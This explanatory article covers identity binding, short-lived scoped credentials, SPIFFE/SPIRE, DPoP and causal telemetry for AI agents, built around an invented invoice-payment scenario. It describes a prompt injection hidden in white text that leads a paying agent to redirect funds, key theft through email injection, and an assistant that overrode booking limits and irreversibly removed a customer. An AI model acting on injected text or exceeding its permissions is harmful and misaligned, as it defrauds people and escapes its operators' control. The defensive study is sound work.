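# Identity binding, short-lived scoped credentials and causal telemetry for AI agents

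## How AI agents get access to systems, and what goes wrong

Identity binding, short-lived scoped credentials and causal telemetry are three security practices for AI agents that act on computer systems. Identity binding ties each running copy of an agent to a person or organisation responsible for it. Short-lived scoped credentials give that copy narrow permissions that expire within minutes or hours. Causal telemetry records what the agent does and links each action to whatever prompted it. Agents reach other systems through keys and logins, often ones they share with other programs or borrow from a person. When something goes wrong, investigators may be unable to tell from the logs which agent acted, on whose behalf or why. All three practices respond to this problem.

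### What an agent is

An AI agent is software built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what text comes next. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as hybrids of AI models and conventional software. The division of labour between the two matters for security. The model only produces text, and for everything else it relies on tools, which are functions that the surrounding software can run. Some tools fetch information, for example by searching a folder. Others change something, for example by sending an email, running a command or moving money.

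The model and the software around it work in a loop. The software sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and the input values for it. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and sends it all back to the model, which picks the next step. This exchange can repeat many times before the agent returns an answer, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own task, tools and history. Many instances can share one model and have different permissions.

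### A payment run, and the credential behind it

In an invented example, a clerk in a company's accounts department asks an agent to pay the week's approved invoices. This paying agent can reach three systems: the invoice store, where suppliers' documents arrive as PDFs; the ledger, which lists the suppliers, their bank details and the invoices a manager has approved; and an outside firm's payment service, which moves the money. The paying agent has a second agent, the reading agent, open each document and return the supplier's name, the amount, the due date and anything else that seems relevant to payment.

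One invoice contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to change the payee's bank details to a new account number before paying. A person looking at the page would miss it.

When the paying agent's model chooses a payment, the agent's software turns that choice into a web request. The request contains the payee, the account, the amount and a credential, which is data that proves an identity or a permission. The credential is often a bearer token. Jones and Hardt (2012), in the internet standard *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define this as a token that any holder can use in every way that any other holder can, without proving control of a secret key. The software sends the token as a string of characters in the request's header, after the words "Authorization: Bearer". The payment service checks the token and then either carries out the request or refuses it.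 The standard has one error code for an expired token and another for a valid token whose scope, meaning the operations it permits, does not cover the request.

Agents now commonly find and call outside tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. The June 2025 version, Model Context Protocol (2025), requires the agent's software to attach the token to every web request, even within a single session. The July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026), leaves authorisation optional. It also directs tool programs that exchange data with the agent locally rather than over the web to take whatever credentials the machine's settings already hold, which on the clerk's laptop may well be the clerk's own.

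When a request arrives, authentication establishes who is asking, and authorisation determines what that party may do. The principal is the party in whose name the system authorises an action, and it can be a person, an organisation or a program. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines the principal in its glossary as "the unit of accountability". In the payment run, the clerk, the company and each of the two agents could all be principals, and which of them the payment service can recognise depends on the credential. A bearer token works much better for authorisation than for authentication, because it shows that somebody once granted a permission but not who is presenting it now.

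The same 1975 article set out the principle of least privilege, that every program and user should work with only the permissions the job requires. By that standard, the reading agent needs only to open invoices, and the paying agent has no obvious need to edit bank details.

### How the hidden instruction works

Suppose the company ignored that principle and gave the paying agent full access to the ledger. The reading agent reports the amount due and adds that the supplier's bank details have changed. The paying agent's model receives that sentence in the same stream of text as the clerk's request. It calls the tool that edits the ledger, then the tool that pays, and the money goes to whoever wrote the white text.

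In prompt injection, text that an agent reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the model that scores it to approve the application. The article compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. Programmers can stop SQL injection with queries that keep the command and the data apart, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model doesn't separate the two. It predicts what comes next from a single sequence of text, and David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Filters and special training make an attack harder, but an attacker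 can reword an instruction in endless ways.

An attacker may not need to give the agent an instruction. Kim and colleagues list a separate kind of attack in which an outsider supplies false data, such as a value for a sensitive financial parameter, and the agent uses it. For example, an invoice could have the wrong account number in the usual place, and a filter that looks for suspicious commands would not catch it.

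Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using authority that they themselves lack. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 account of an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

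Hardy traced the problem to the compiler holding authority from two sources, the user and the system, with no way to specify which to use for a given file. Hardy favoured solving this with capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would write there using only the user's authority.

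The paying agent is in a similar but worse position. Hardy's compiler had fixed code, which engineers could correct once they understood the fault. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should use safeguards outside the model to limit what a confused model can do. The article repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A stranger who sends an invoice has no right to edit the ledger, so an agent that reads the invoice should not have that right either. Splitting the work between two agents does not by itself satisfy the rule. Even if the reading agent has no dangerous permissions, its report carries the stranger's words to the paying agent, which has them.

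### One name for every actor

Some weeks later the real supplier complains that it has not been paid, and someone at the company opens the payment service's log. The entry has a time, an amount, a destination account and the name that belongs to the credential. How useful that name is depends on how the company set up its agents.

One common shortcut is a shared API key, a long string that a service issues to a customer and that works for any program presenting it until somebody cancels it. If the accounts department keeps one key in a configuration file for all its software, every request is logged under the department's name, though it could have come from the paying agent, the reading agent, a colleague's agent, the script that pays salaries, or an outsider who found the file. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, warns that such keys are often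 left unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that even an agent with strict limits may find a stray credential and use it. Saltzer and Schroeder's term for this kind of arrangement is a "protection group", a principal that several individuals may use. If the principal is the unit of accountability, the log can't show which member of the group made a request.

The other shortcut is to let the agent use the clerk's login. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) observes that every later log then shows the agent's action as the clerk's. An innocent clerk can't use the log to prove they did nothing wrong, and a clerk who diverted the money on purpose can try to blame the agent. NIST notes that people now commonly give agents their logins, although this breaks a core tenet of access management. It adds that the practice is especially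 troublesome in financial transactions, where the parties need evidence that nobody can credibly deny.

Giving the paying agent its own key would help, though perhaps less than expected. If the whole department uses that agent, the agent's name in the log does not identify the clerk who asked for the payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this as one form of "principal attribution failure", alongside shared credentials and identity systems that never linked the agent to an accountable owner. The paper attributes these failures to gaps in the organisation's own controls, because mature standards can already close those gaps.

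A poor record also helps an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other cyber agencies, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments through the agent. Because the agent is a trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate and the attack is discovered late.

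An agent is harder to trace when it belongs to someone else. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes how the evidence is then split between the service that was harmed and the company that supplies the model. The service has the network traffic and the accounts involved, while the model company has detailed logs tied to a customer but no efficient way to find the right session among many. In the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI as the vendor responsible. Attribution came only once the two companies' investigations connected. The paper also notes that human attackers pose the same difficulty.

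### Why agents make an old problem worse

Companies have run programs on shared accounts for decades. If an investigator knows that an ordinary program held the key, they can read its code and list everything it could have done, which they can't do for an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) attributes this difference to the fact that an agent assembles its steps while it runs, from text that mixes the user's instructions with whatever the agent has just read. The user states a goal, and two ways of reaching it may involve different systems and require different permissions.

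An agent can cause harm without an attacker being involved. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that was asked to book gym classes in Australia and changed the booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The user had approved neither action. Similarly, a payment agent whose transfer fails could look for another account number. Permission to use the payment service would not prevent this because, as Oswal and Cadeddu note, a rule that lets an agent reach a payments system does not specify which payments it may make.

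Agents also start other agents. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that operators cannot always see these chains of delegation, in which one party passes part of its authority to another. Its guidance includes a second scenario similar to the payment run: several agents approve payments together, one payment goes wrong, and the fragmented logs make it hard to establish which component caused the error. Running the task again may not identify the cause, since the same prompt can lead to different actions. The instance may also no longer exist by then. Oswal and Cadeddu, who build a control system for agents at the company Aurite AI, note that an instance may last only as long as a single task. They argue from design and report no measured outcomes, but this point follows from how people deploy agents.

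### What an investigator needs to know

The person reading the payment log wants to know which agent acted and for whom, what authority it had, and what caused it to act. *Auditable Agents* (2026) sets a similar test, that records should be sufficient to determine what happened, whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. Booth and colleagues divide their planned project into identification, authorisation, delegation, logging and the tracking of data flows, and these five areas fit fairly well under the same three questions.

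Identity binding addresses which agent acted and for whom. It authenticates an accountable identity and links that identity to the agent instance or its actions. For example, the log entry for a payment can then include the specific agent that made it and the clerk the agent was working for, instead of just the accounts department.

Establishing what an agent was authorized to do requires short-lived scoped credentials. If the paying agent's token had covered only payments to approved suppliers during one afternoon, the investigator could have worked out what the agent was able to do at the time of the transfer. The same limits might have prevented the loss, because the system would have rejected an attempt to edit bank details with a token that lacked that permission.

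Neither practice would explain why the agent changed the account number. For that, the company needs causal telemetry, which consists of records that the systems emit about their own operation, where each event refers to the earlier event that triggered or informed it. An investigator could then trace the transfer to the edit in the ledger, the edit to the reading agent's report, and the report to one PDF in the invoice store.

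## What it means to bind an identity to an agent

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines identity binding as authenticating an identity and then linking it to an agent, an agent instance or its actions. The identity is a legal one, belonging to a person or an organisation. The paper compares it to a car's number plate, which a registry connects to somebody the police can find, although the plate itself does not describe the driver.

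In the payment run, the clerk might sign in with a password and a phone, which authenticates the clerk. The company's software would then start an instance of the paying agent and record that this instance is working for this clerk. Companies often do only one of these two steps. With a shared API key, someone once signed in to get the key, but nothing connects that person to the instance now using it. An agent that only writes "acting for the clerk" in its requests names the clerk but doesn't prove the link, since any program could write the same words. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treated agents as identities in their own right.

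The link can lead to more than one party. Chan and colleagues note that the employee who uses an agent, the manager who reviews its actions and the company that employs them both could each bear some responsibility. They leave open how finely actions should be linked to identities. Tying every mouse click to an identity is probably infeasible, and they suggest that groups of actions may be a better unit. For the accounts department, a single payment seems about the right unit.

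Binding differs from certification, in which someone vouches for a property of the agent, such as which tools it can use or how it handles sensitive data. A certificate that the reading agent deletes documents after use would not help anyone find the company that runs it. Certification also has not always been reliable. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did none of the checks it claimed. A 2009 study by Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

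An agent ID is a unique identifier for an agent instance, and it can carry other information, including certificates and the bound identity. An ID could connect the reading agent to the paying agent that started it, or show that one instance had dealt with five different services. An ordinary access token can do neither, because it works with a single service. But if the ID were not bound to a person or company, the investigator still wouldn't know whom to contact about the agent.

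### What there is to bind

Binding an agent to **a person or organisation** establishes who must answer for the harm and who can explain the task, stop the agent and perhaps return the money. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls this thin identity and compares it to the rules that make banks check who their customers are. The binding depends on somebody keeping the records up to date. Otherwise, the name in the payment log could belong to someone who left the company a year ago. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project whose contributors include Google, IBM and Intel, proposes a registry for this in its guide *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026). Each entry would list an agent's owner and contact details, its versions, the identities it may use while running, and whether it is active or revoked.

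**The code, model and configuration.** A company can identify what software was running by using hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. Changing even one character of a file gives a different hash. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a signed manifest that lists the code's hash, its version and who signed it. It also recommends attestation, which checks that the loaded software matches the manifest. One threat it considers is an attacker who replaces the approved model while the agent keeps its credentials. After the fraudulent transfer, an investigator could use the manifest to establish whether the paying agent was the version the company had tested.

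**The running instance.** If the department runs forty copies of the paying agent on a Friday afternoon, they all have the same owner and the same code, so only a separate identity for each instance can show which copy opened the bad invoice. The coalition's guide recommends such identities, but for groups of collaborating agents it also describes sharing one service account with a group label. Sharing an account would bring back the problem of the department's shared key.

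An agent can sign its requests with a private cryptographic key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. A valid signature shows which key signed the request, so a remote service can check the binding without trusting whoever relays the message. The signature alone does not show what program is running or who is operating it. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who steals an agent's key can run different code and still produce valid signatures.

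### Lasting names and fresh credentials

An agent can keep one identity for years or receive a new one each time it runs. The coalition's guide recommends both. Its summary proposes a short-lived identity tied to verifiable claims, such as the signature of the agent's current code and model, which systems would check at every critical operation. Later it recommends that agents have a "unique, persistent identity that survives their entire lifecycle". The two recommendations are compatible if the persistent identity belongs to the registered agent and the short-lived one to an instance. In the guide's invoice agent example, which roughly follows this arrangement, the platform registers a description of the agent's code, configuration and policy, then issues an identity to the instance it starts.

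Workload identity, which companies already use for ordinary programs, combines a stable name with credentials that expire quickly. In SPIFFE, a widely used standard for workload identity, the name can be general. The guide's sample name ends in "invoice-agent", so every copy of that agent could present it. A company that wants to tell the copies apart would need to log something more specific.

| What happens | With one lasting name | With a fresh identity for each instance |
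|---|---|---|
| The agent restarts | Its history stays together, but the name does not reveal whether the restart loaded different software. | The log separates the two runs, but the history breaks up unless each identity points back to the registered agent. |
| The agent copies itself | All the copies look like one actor. | Copies that request their own identity are distinguishable. A copy that reuses the original's credential is not. |
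| The agent outlives the user's session | It can still prove its name and finish the job, but the name does not show whether the user's permission still stands. | The identity expires, which limits a forgotten agent. A long job needs renewals, and somebody has to decide whether to grant them. |

*SoulAuth* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for a lasting name. It describes an open-source identity system for people and long-lived agents that keeps each agent's identity record separate from its credentials, login sessions and the machine it runs on. Replacing a key or moving to another server leaves the identity unchanged, so old log entries still point to the same agent. The system never gives a retired identifier to another agent, because that would make the old entries ambiguous.

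An agent's identity can stay the same while trust in it changes. If the company revokes the paying agent's key, it is still the same agent, but services may have to stop accepting logins made with that key. Wang and colleagues also think that many programs do not need a lasting identity, such as a process that handles one request under an application that takes full responsibility for it. The reading agent might be one of these programs, but its report misled the paying agent, so the company would still want a record of which instance wrote the report.

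SoulAuth's own tests show that the separation is hard to achieve. Version 0.1.0 passed 188 unit tests, 355 integration assertions and 61 checks of whether the software follows the design, but nine more design checks remained unmet. Some audit events still refer to a human user account instead of the lasting identity, a significant gap because investigators rely on those events. Wang and colleagues describe the result as partial conformance.

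Copying is the hardest of the three cases in the table. Otsuka and colleagues explain that anyone with access can duplicate a model, a packaged program or a key, and that the duplicates are cryptographically identical. Tying a credential to particular protected hardware makes cloning harder, but they do not think it solves the problem.

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an imagined household in 2030. A home assistant is asked to fix a slow internet connection and starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection. If each instance had received an identity from a registry that kept its records, the investigators could at least have established which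 agents existed at the time and who had started them.

For the payment run, the company could log both the agent's lasting name and the identity of the instance that made the transfer. It could then use the name to link the transfer to earlier incidents involving the same agent, and the instance identity to trace it to a single run.

### When the agent changes

A digital certificate is a signed statement that ties a name to a key for a set period. Suppose the paying agent receives one on Monday, when its tools can read the ledger and make payments. On Wednesday somebody installs a plug-in that can edit bank details. The name and key have not changed, so the certificate remains valid, even though the agent can now do something nobody considered on Monday. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) calls this silent capability escalation and proposes a certificate that stops working when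 the agent's tools change.

The issuer first lists every tool with its identifier, its version, a hash of its code and its permissions. It puts the list in a standard order, computes one hash of the whole list and includes that hash in the certificate, along with the model's provider, name and version. When the agent later asks for access, the checking system computes the hash again from the tools the agent has at that moment. It grants access only if

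*H*(tools now) = *H*(tools in the certificate).

Wednesday's plug-in would change the left-hand side, so the agent would lose access until a person or organisation authorised it again. The calculation excludes conversations and memories, so ordinary work does not invalidate the certificate. The check is weaker for tools whose code is secret, because the hash covers only their public description (name, version and interface). A supplier could change what such a tool does without changing its description, and the hash would still match.

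The checks add little delay. On an Apple M2 computer, verifying a chain of certificates took about 97 microseconds. An alternative version lets an agent prove that it holds a valid certificate without revealing its full list of tools. Verifying that proof took 13.8 milliseconds. In a group of five agents making real model calls, all of Zhou's checks and record-keeping added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about 60 seconds, or less than 0.02%.

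Zhou also staged seven attacks on such a group, including an added tool, a replaced tool and a swapped model. The system detected all seven and raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs, though that sample is still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 3.3%. Because Zhou designed both the attacks and the defence, the result mainly shows that the checks work as intended and is weaker evidence of how they would perform against an attacker who had studied them.

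A certificate that names a model does not prove that the agent used it. To check whether it did, Zhou runs the recorded input through the named model again and compares the outputs. This method depends on the model giving similar answers each time, but across nine models, the average similarity between repeated answers ranged from 0.169 to 0.987, where 1 means identical text.

Lin and colleagues built BAID to provide stronger evidence about the code. It forms an agent's identifier from a hash of the program, a hash of its configuration, a name and the owner's identifier. The owner registers the agent's identifier on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single party can quietly alter. When the agent deals with another party, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The proof shows that the operator's face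 matches the owner's stored template, that the configuration matches the registered one, and that the registered program carried out each step.

This takes much more computation. On an Apple M1, producing the proof took 15 seconds for the face check, 31 seconds for the configuration and 38 to 40 seconds for each of three exchanges, about 160 seconds in total. Verification took between 14 and 93 milliseconds and grew slower with each exchange, because every proof includes a check of the ones before it. On an Ethereum test network, registering an agent used 507,763 gas and updating its record used 128,837. Gas is the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation.

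Zhou objects that BAID's program hash stays the same when an agent discovers a new tool while running. That seems right, although BAID's configuration hash would presumably change if someone added the tool to the configuration. BAID's proof also can't show which model produced an answer, only which server sent it, because the language model runs on another company's servers.

A wait of two or three minutes is probably acceptable for a weekly payment run, but it is too long for an agent that takes hundreds of steps. For most companies, Zhou's check looks like the better place to start, because it adds almost no overhead and colleagues add convenient plug-ins more often than attackers replace the program.

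Under the coalition's guide, an agent that fails a check would immediately be blocked from high-impact actions, and the process of revoking its identity would begin. The guide also requires a company that retires an agent to cancel the agent's tokens, erase its private keys and withdraw any permissions the agent has passed on to others.

### The privacy objection

Binding requires somebody to collect personal information, which can leak. Chan and colleagues add that losing anonymity, or even fearing its loss, can expose people to harassment, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. They conclude that binding may not be appropriate for every use of agents. These concerns matter little in the payment run, where the company already knows who its clerk is, but much more when someone uses an agent to send documents to a journalist.

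One reply is that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity and release it only to authorised parties, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national system of this kind in China, with a public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026. One government agency holds the person's identity, and another holds the link between that person and the agent. The businesses that deal with the agent have neither. Only an authorised tracing authority, acting under due legal process, can combine the two records. Because both agencies belong to the same government, the system protects people from companies much better than it protects them from the state, and a whistleblower with evidence against an official would have good reason not to rely on it.

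Pseudonyms offer a different kind of protection. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes giving an agent a separate partial identity in each field where it works, such as finance or supply chains, and disclosing only the details that each field requires. A supplier and a payment service would then see different identifiers, making it harder for them, or an investigator, to combine their records. Otsuka and colleagues see a basic conflict here, because useful audit logs connect events across agents and over time, while privacy requires keeping those events apart. They know of no framework that provides both useful logs and privacy. Even a proof that hides everything in a credential leaves a record of when an agent proved its identity and to whom.

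Proof of personhood discloses even less, showing that a real person is behind an agent but not which one. BAID uses a version of this at registration, when an approved institution checks the user and the blockchain receives only a proof that the check succeeded. If each person can obtain only one such proof, it helps against Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. Chan and colleagues mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and creating fake accounts to stream it. But a supplier whose payment has gone missing gains very little from knowing that a person was involved. For payments, an identity that an authorised party can uncover seems a better compromise.

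### Where binding stops

Being named in a log does not make a person liable. Arbel and colleagues call identifying the person in charge a necessary first step, after which the law may or may not hold that person responsible. Otsuka and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had yet established a liability framework for autonomous agents. In the payment run, the log might correctly name the clerk, who only asked for approved invoices to be paid. But the fault could lie with whoever gave the agent full access to the ledger, or with the firm that supplied the agent.

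Arbel and colleagues doubt that naming people will be enough once agents work for long periods with little supervision. They argue that the law will also need "thick identity", which distinguishes agents as lasting actors with stable goals, so that penalties can influence the agents directly. They propose a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AI systems, whose actions would have legal effect only if they carried the company's digital certificate. Their argument depends on a prediction that the AI systems in charge would guard the company's money and computing power, and therefore share control only with systems that had the same goals. Nobody has tried such a company, and giving each instance an identifier would not provide thick identity, since many instances can pursue one goal.

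A binding can also be wrong even when every signature is valid. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who attaches their own key to an agent's identity record instead of stealing the agent's key. The attacker's requests then pass the cryptographic check, and the log records them as the agent's. The company therefore has to protect the registry that holds these records at least as carefully as the keys.

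Binding also does not make an agent behave well. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent's credentials stay valid throughout a prompt injection, because the token still has a correct signature and the model's hash still matches. The hidden text in the invoice does not change the paying agent's code or its list of tools. Even if the company authenticated the clerk, registered the software, identified the instance and kept the key safe, the agent would still send the money to the wrong account.

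## How an agent proves its identity while running

Registering the paying agent achieves little if any program can claim to be that agent. Each time the agent contacts the ledger or the payment service, it needs to supply evidence another program could not simply copy.

An agent usually proves its identity by signing a message with its private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. The service checking it learns whose key it is from a certificate signed by an issuer it already trusts. Certificates aren't secret, so presenting one isn't enough to prove identity. The agent also has to use its private key to sign something new, such as data from the current connection.

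The issuer needs a way to decide who should receive a certificate. If it relied on a password, somebody would have to store the password where the agent can read it, and a thief who copied it could obtain certificates too. Engineers sometimes call this first secret "credential zero" (Vega, 2020, *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*).

### Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE

The SPIFFE standard defines how to write a program's name and the documents that prove it. SPIRE, software that implements the standard, removes the need for credential zero by inspecting the machine and the program before issuing any documents. A central server signs the identity documents, and a helper program runs on every machine. The helper is called an "agent" in SPIRE, but it is unrelated to AI.

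An administrator starts by registering the paying agent on the server. The entry pairs a name with the conditions that a program must meet to receive it. The name could be:

`spiffe://company.example/accounts/paying-agent`

Here "company.example" is the trust domain, which covers all the programs whose documents can be verified with the same root keys. The rest identifies the program. Vega's sample entry, for a payments service, has four conditions. The service must run on an Amazon virtual machine in a particular security group. Within Kubernetes, a system that manages packaged programs across many machines, it must also run in the "payments" section, under the account "pay-svc" and from a package with a specific ID. An identical copy of the service on somebody's laptop would fail the first condition.

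When the helper starts, it has to prove which machine it is running on. On Amazon's cloud, it sends the server an identity document that Amazon supplies to the virtual machine, and the server checks with Amazon that the document is valid. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* lists alternatives for other machines, including a key stored in a security chip and a token that works only once. The server then issues the helper its own identity document and sends it a list of the registered programs that may run on that machine.

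The paying agent can now request its identity document from the helper over a channel that exists only within the machine. It presents no password and doesn't need to know its own name. The helper uses the operating system to identify the calling process and collects facts about it, such as its user account, its program's location on disk and its Kubernetes namespace. If these match the registered conditions, the helper sends the agent the document.

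The document is usually a certificate. The paying agent receives it with the matching private key and the public keys it needs to check other programs' certificates. The helper creates the private key on the machine, so the key never crosses the network. SPIRE can also issue signed tokens, but Vega advises using certificates whenever possible because an attacker who intercepts a token can reuse it.

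The certificate lasts one hour by default. The helper supplies a new key and certificate before the old ones expire, so an agent can keep proving its identity through a long job without anyone storing a permanent secret.

Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity can distinguish thousands of simultaneous copies of an agent. With SPIRE, this seems to depend on the setup. In SPIFFE's walkthrough, the helper fetches documents for the registered entries in advance and caches them, so two copies on one machine that meet the same conditions would probably receive the same document.

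SPIRE also leaves authorisation to other systems, so the payment service still needs its own rules about what the paying agent may do. Because the service belongs to another firm with its own trust domain, it must obtain the company's public keys before it can check the agent's certificate. SPIFFE supports this through federation, in which each organisation publishes its current keys at an agreed address.

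The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on workload identity called WIMSE. One of its designs pairs an identity token with a proof token that the program signs using its own key, so the identity token alone is not enough to prove identity. Of the ten standards, regulations and guidelines that Otsuka and colleagues assessed for agents in April 2026, they rated only WIMSE and SPIFFE, counted as one, ready for production. A more ambitious IETF draft written for agents still had unfinished security sections. Kalyanasundaram, in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* (2026), calls workload identity a natural foundation but points out that it identifies the service better than the person the service is working for.

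### Making a stolen token useless

TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, normally requires only the server to prove its identity, but mutual TLS requires the client to do so too. Each side presents a certificate and uses its private key to sign data from the start of the connection. The payment service would check the paying agent's signature, confirm that a trusted issuer signed the agent's certificate and read the SPIFFE name in it. An attacker who had copied the certificate but not the private key could not complete the connection.

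Kalyanasundaram recommends matching the strength of the credential to the task. A simple shared secret may be enough for a low-risk agent in a controlled environment, but an agent that moves money should use keys like these and sometimes wait for a person's approval.

Mutual TLS proves the agent's identity only to the computer at the other end of the connection. Many companies put a load balancer or similar intermediary in front of their services. The intermediary ends the agent's connection and opens another one to the service, so the service can't check the agent's signature itself.

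Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) avoids this problem by putting the proof inside the web request. Fett, Campbell and colleagues designed it mainly to stop people from using stolen access tokens (*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, RFC 9449, 2023). When the paying agent's software requests a token, it attaches a signed proof that includes its public key, and the server issuing the token ties the token to that key. The software must create a new proof for every request it makes with the token.

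| Part of the proof | In a payment request | How the payment service uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | The paying agent's key | Checks the signature and confirms that the token is tied to this key |
| Method and address | A request to create something, sent to the service's payments address | Compares both with the actual request |
| Token hash | A fingerprint of the access token | Compares it with the token in the request |
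| Time and unique ID | When the software made the proof, and a random value | Rejects old proofs and can reject repeats |
| Nonce (optional) | An unpredictable value the service recently supplied | Rejects proofs that someone prepared in advance |

Someone who finds the paying agent's token in a log or configuration file can't use it without the private key. A dishonest service that receives the token can't use it at another service, for the same reason. Companies could also prevent misuse by a dishonest service by issuing each token for one named service, but Fett and colleagues report that many have found this too cumbersome.

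A DPoP proof covers a request's method and address but not its body, where a payment request would normally contain the payee, account number and amount. TLS has to prevent changes to the body in transit. A valid proof is evidence that someone with the agent's key sent a request to the payments address at a certain time, but not that the account number was right. DPoP also doesn't identify the sender, because a key can work without a name attached, so the company would still need SPIFFE or something similar.

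Hostile code inside the client can also get around DPoP. Fett and colleagues give the example of a malicious script in a web page, which can have the browser sign proofs even if it can't extract the key. They think DPoP itself most likely has no feasible defence against this. Such a script could also create proofs with future timestamps and send them to an attacker, which is why the standard lets a service require a nonce. A malicious plug-in inside the paying agent's software could do much the same.

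### Visiting a stranger's website

These methods work best when the agent and the service have a prior arrangement. But the paying agent might need to download a missing invoice from the website of a supplier it has never dealt with. The supplier has no account for the agent and can't easily tell it from a program copying the whole site.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes that automated programs sign their web requests. The work, done at Cloudflare and Google, became part of an IETF effort called Web Bot Auth. An agent's operator publishes its public keys in a directory at a standard location on its website. The agent's software signs each request, and the IETF draft also lets it add a "Signature-Agent" header that shows where to find the keys. The supplier's site fetches the keys and checks the signature.

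The site learns from the signature which operator's key signed the request, but not which clerk wanted the invoice. A companion IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), also lets the operator publish a card describing the agent's identity, purpose and expected request rate. The operator writes this card itself, so the site still has to judge whether to believe it.

The standard was still at an early stage in autumn 2026. On 1 September the working group accepted the signature proposal as version 00 of its own draft, IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). According to *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal website, the group had planned to submit finished specifications by 30 April. The explainer also reports that Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, already checks these signatures. Cloudflare supports only one signature algorithm.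 It doesn't check nonces, so an attacker who copied a signed request could presumably replay it until the signature expired. Cloudflare recommends that signatures expire after about a minute.

If the attacking agent had signed its requests, the signatures might have led Hugging Face to OpenAI much sooner in the 2026 intrusion, but an attacker can leave the signature out. The scheme seems most useful to honest operators, whose agents can ask for better treatment than anonymous traffic receives.

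### Where to keep the private key

All these methods fail if someone copies the private key. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, explain that agents' keys are often stored in plain files or settings that any tool the agent runs can read. Password vaults and isolated containers are safer, but the key still enters ordinary memory at some point. They cite OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, where a prompt injection sent by email exposed private keys in under five minutes.

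The key should never enter the model's context. Anything there can end up in the model's output, and a hidden instruction could make the model send the key to an attacker. The model also doesn't need the key, because it only has to choose a payment and the surrounding software can arrange the signature.

SPIRE normally gives the private key to the program it has identified, which in the payment run is the software around the model. Vega also describes a more protective setup in which a separate proxy program uses the key to open mutual TLS connections for the agent.

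In *AgentKernel*, a design by Zou, Guo and colleagues (September 2026), a security program outside the agent, called the kernel, creates the private key and never releases it. The agent receives only a handle, a reference it can use to request signatures. For extra protection, the kernel can keep the key in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware meant to keep its contents from the operating system. The kernel also controls the agent's access to its model, tools and stored data. If the agent has another route to any of these, such as a leftover password, it can bypass the kernel's checks.

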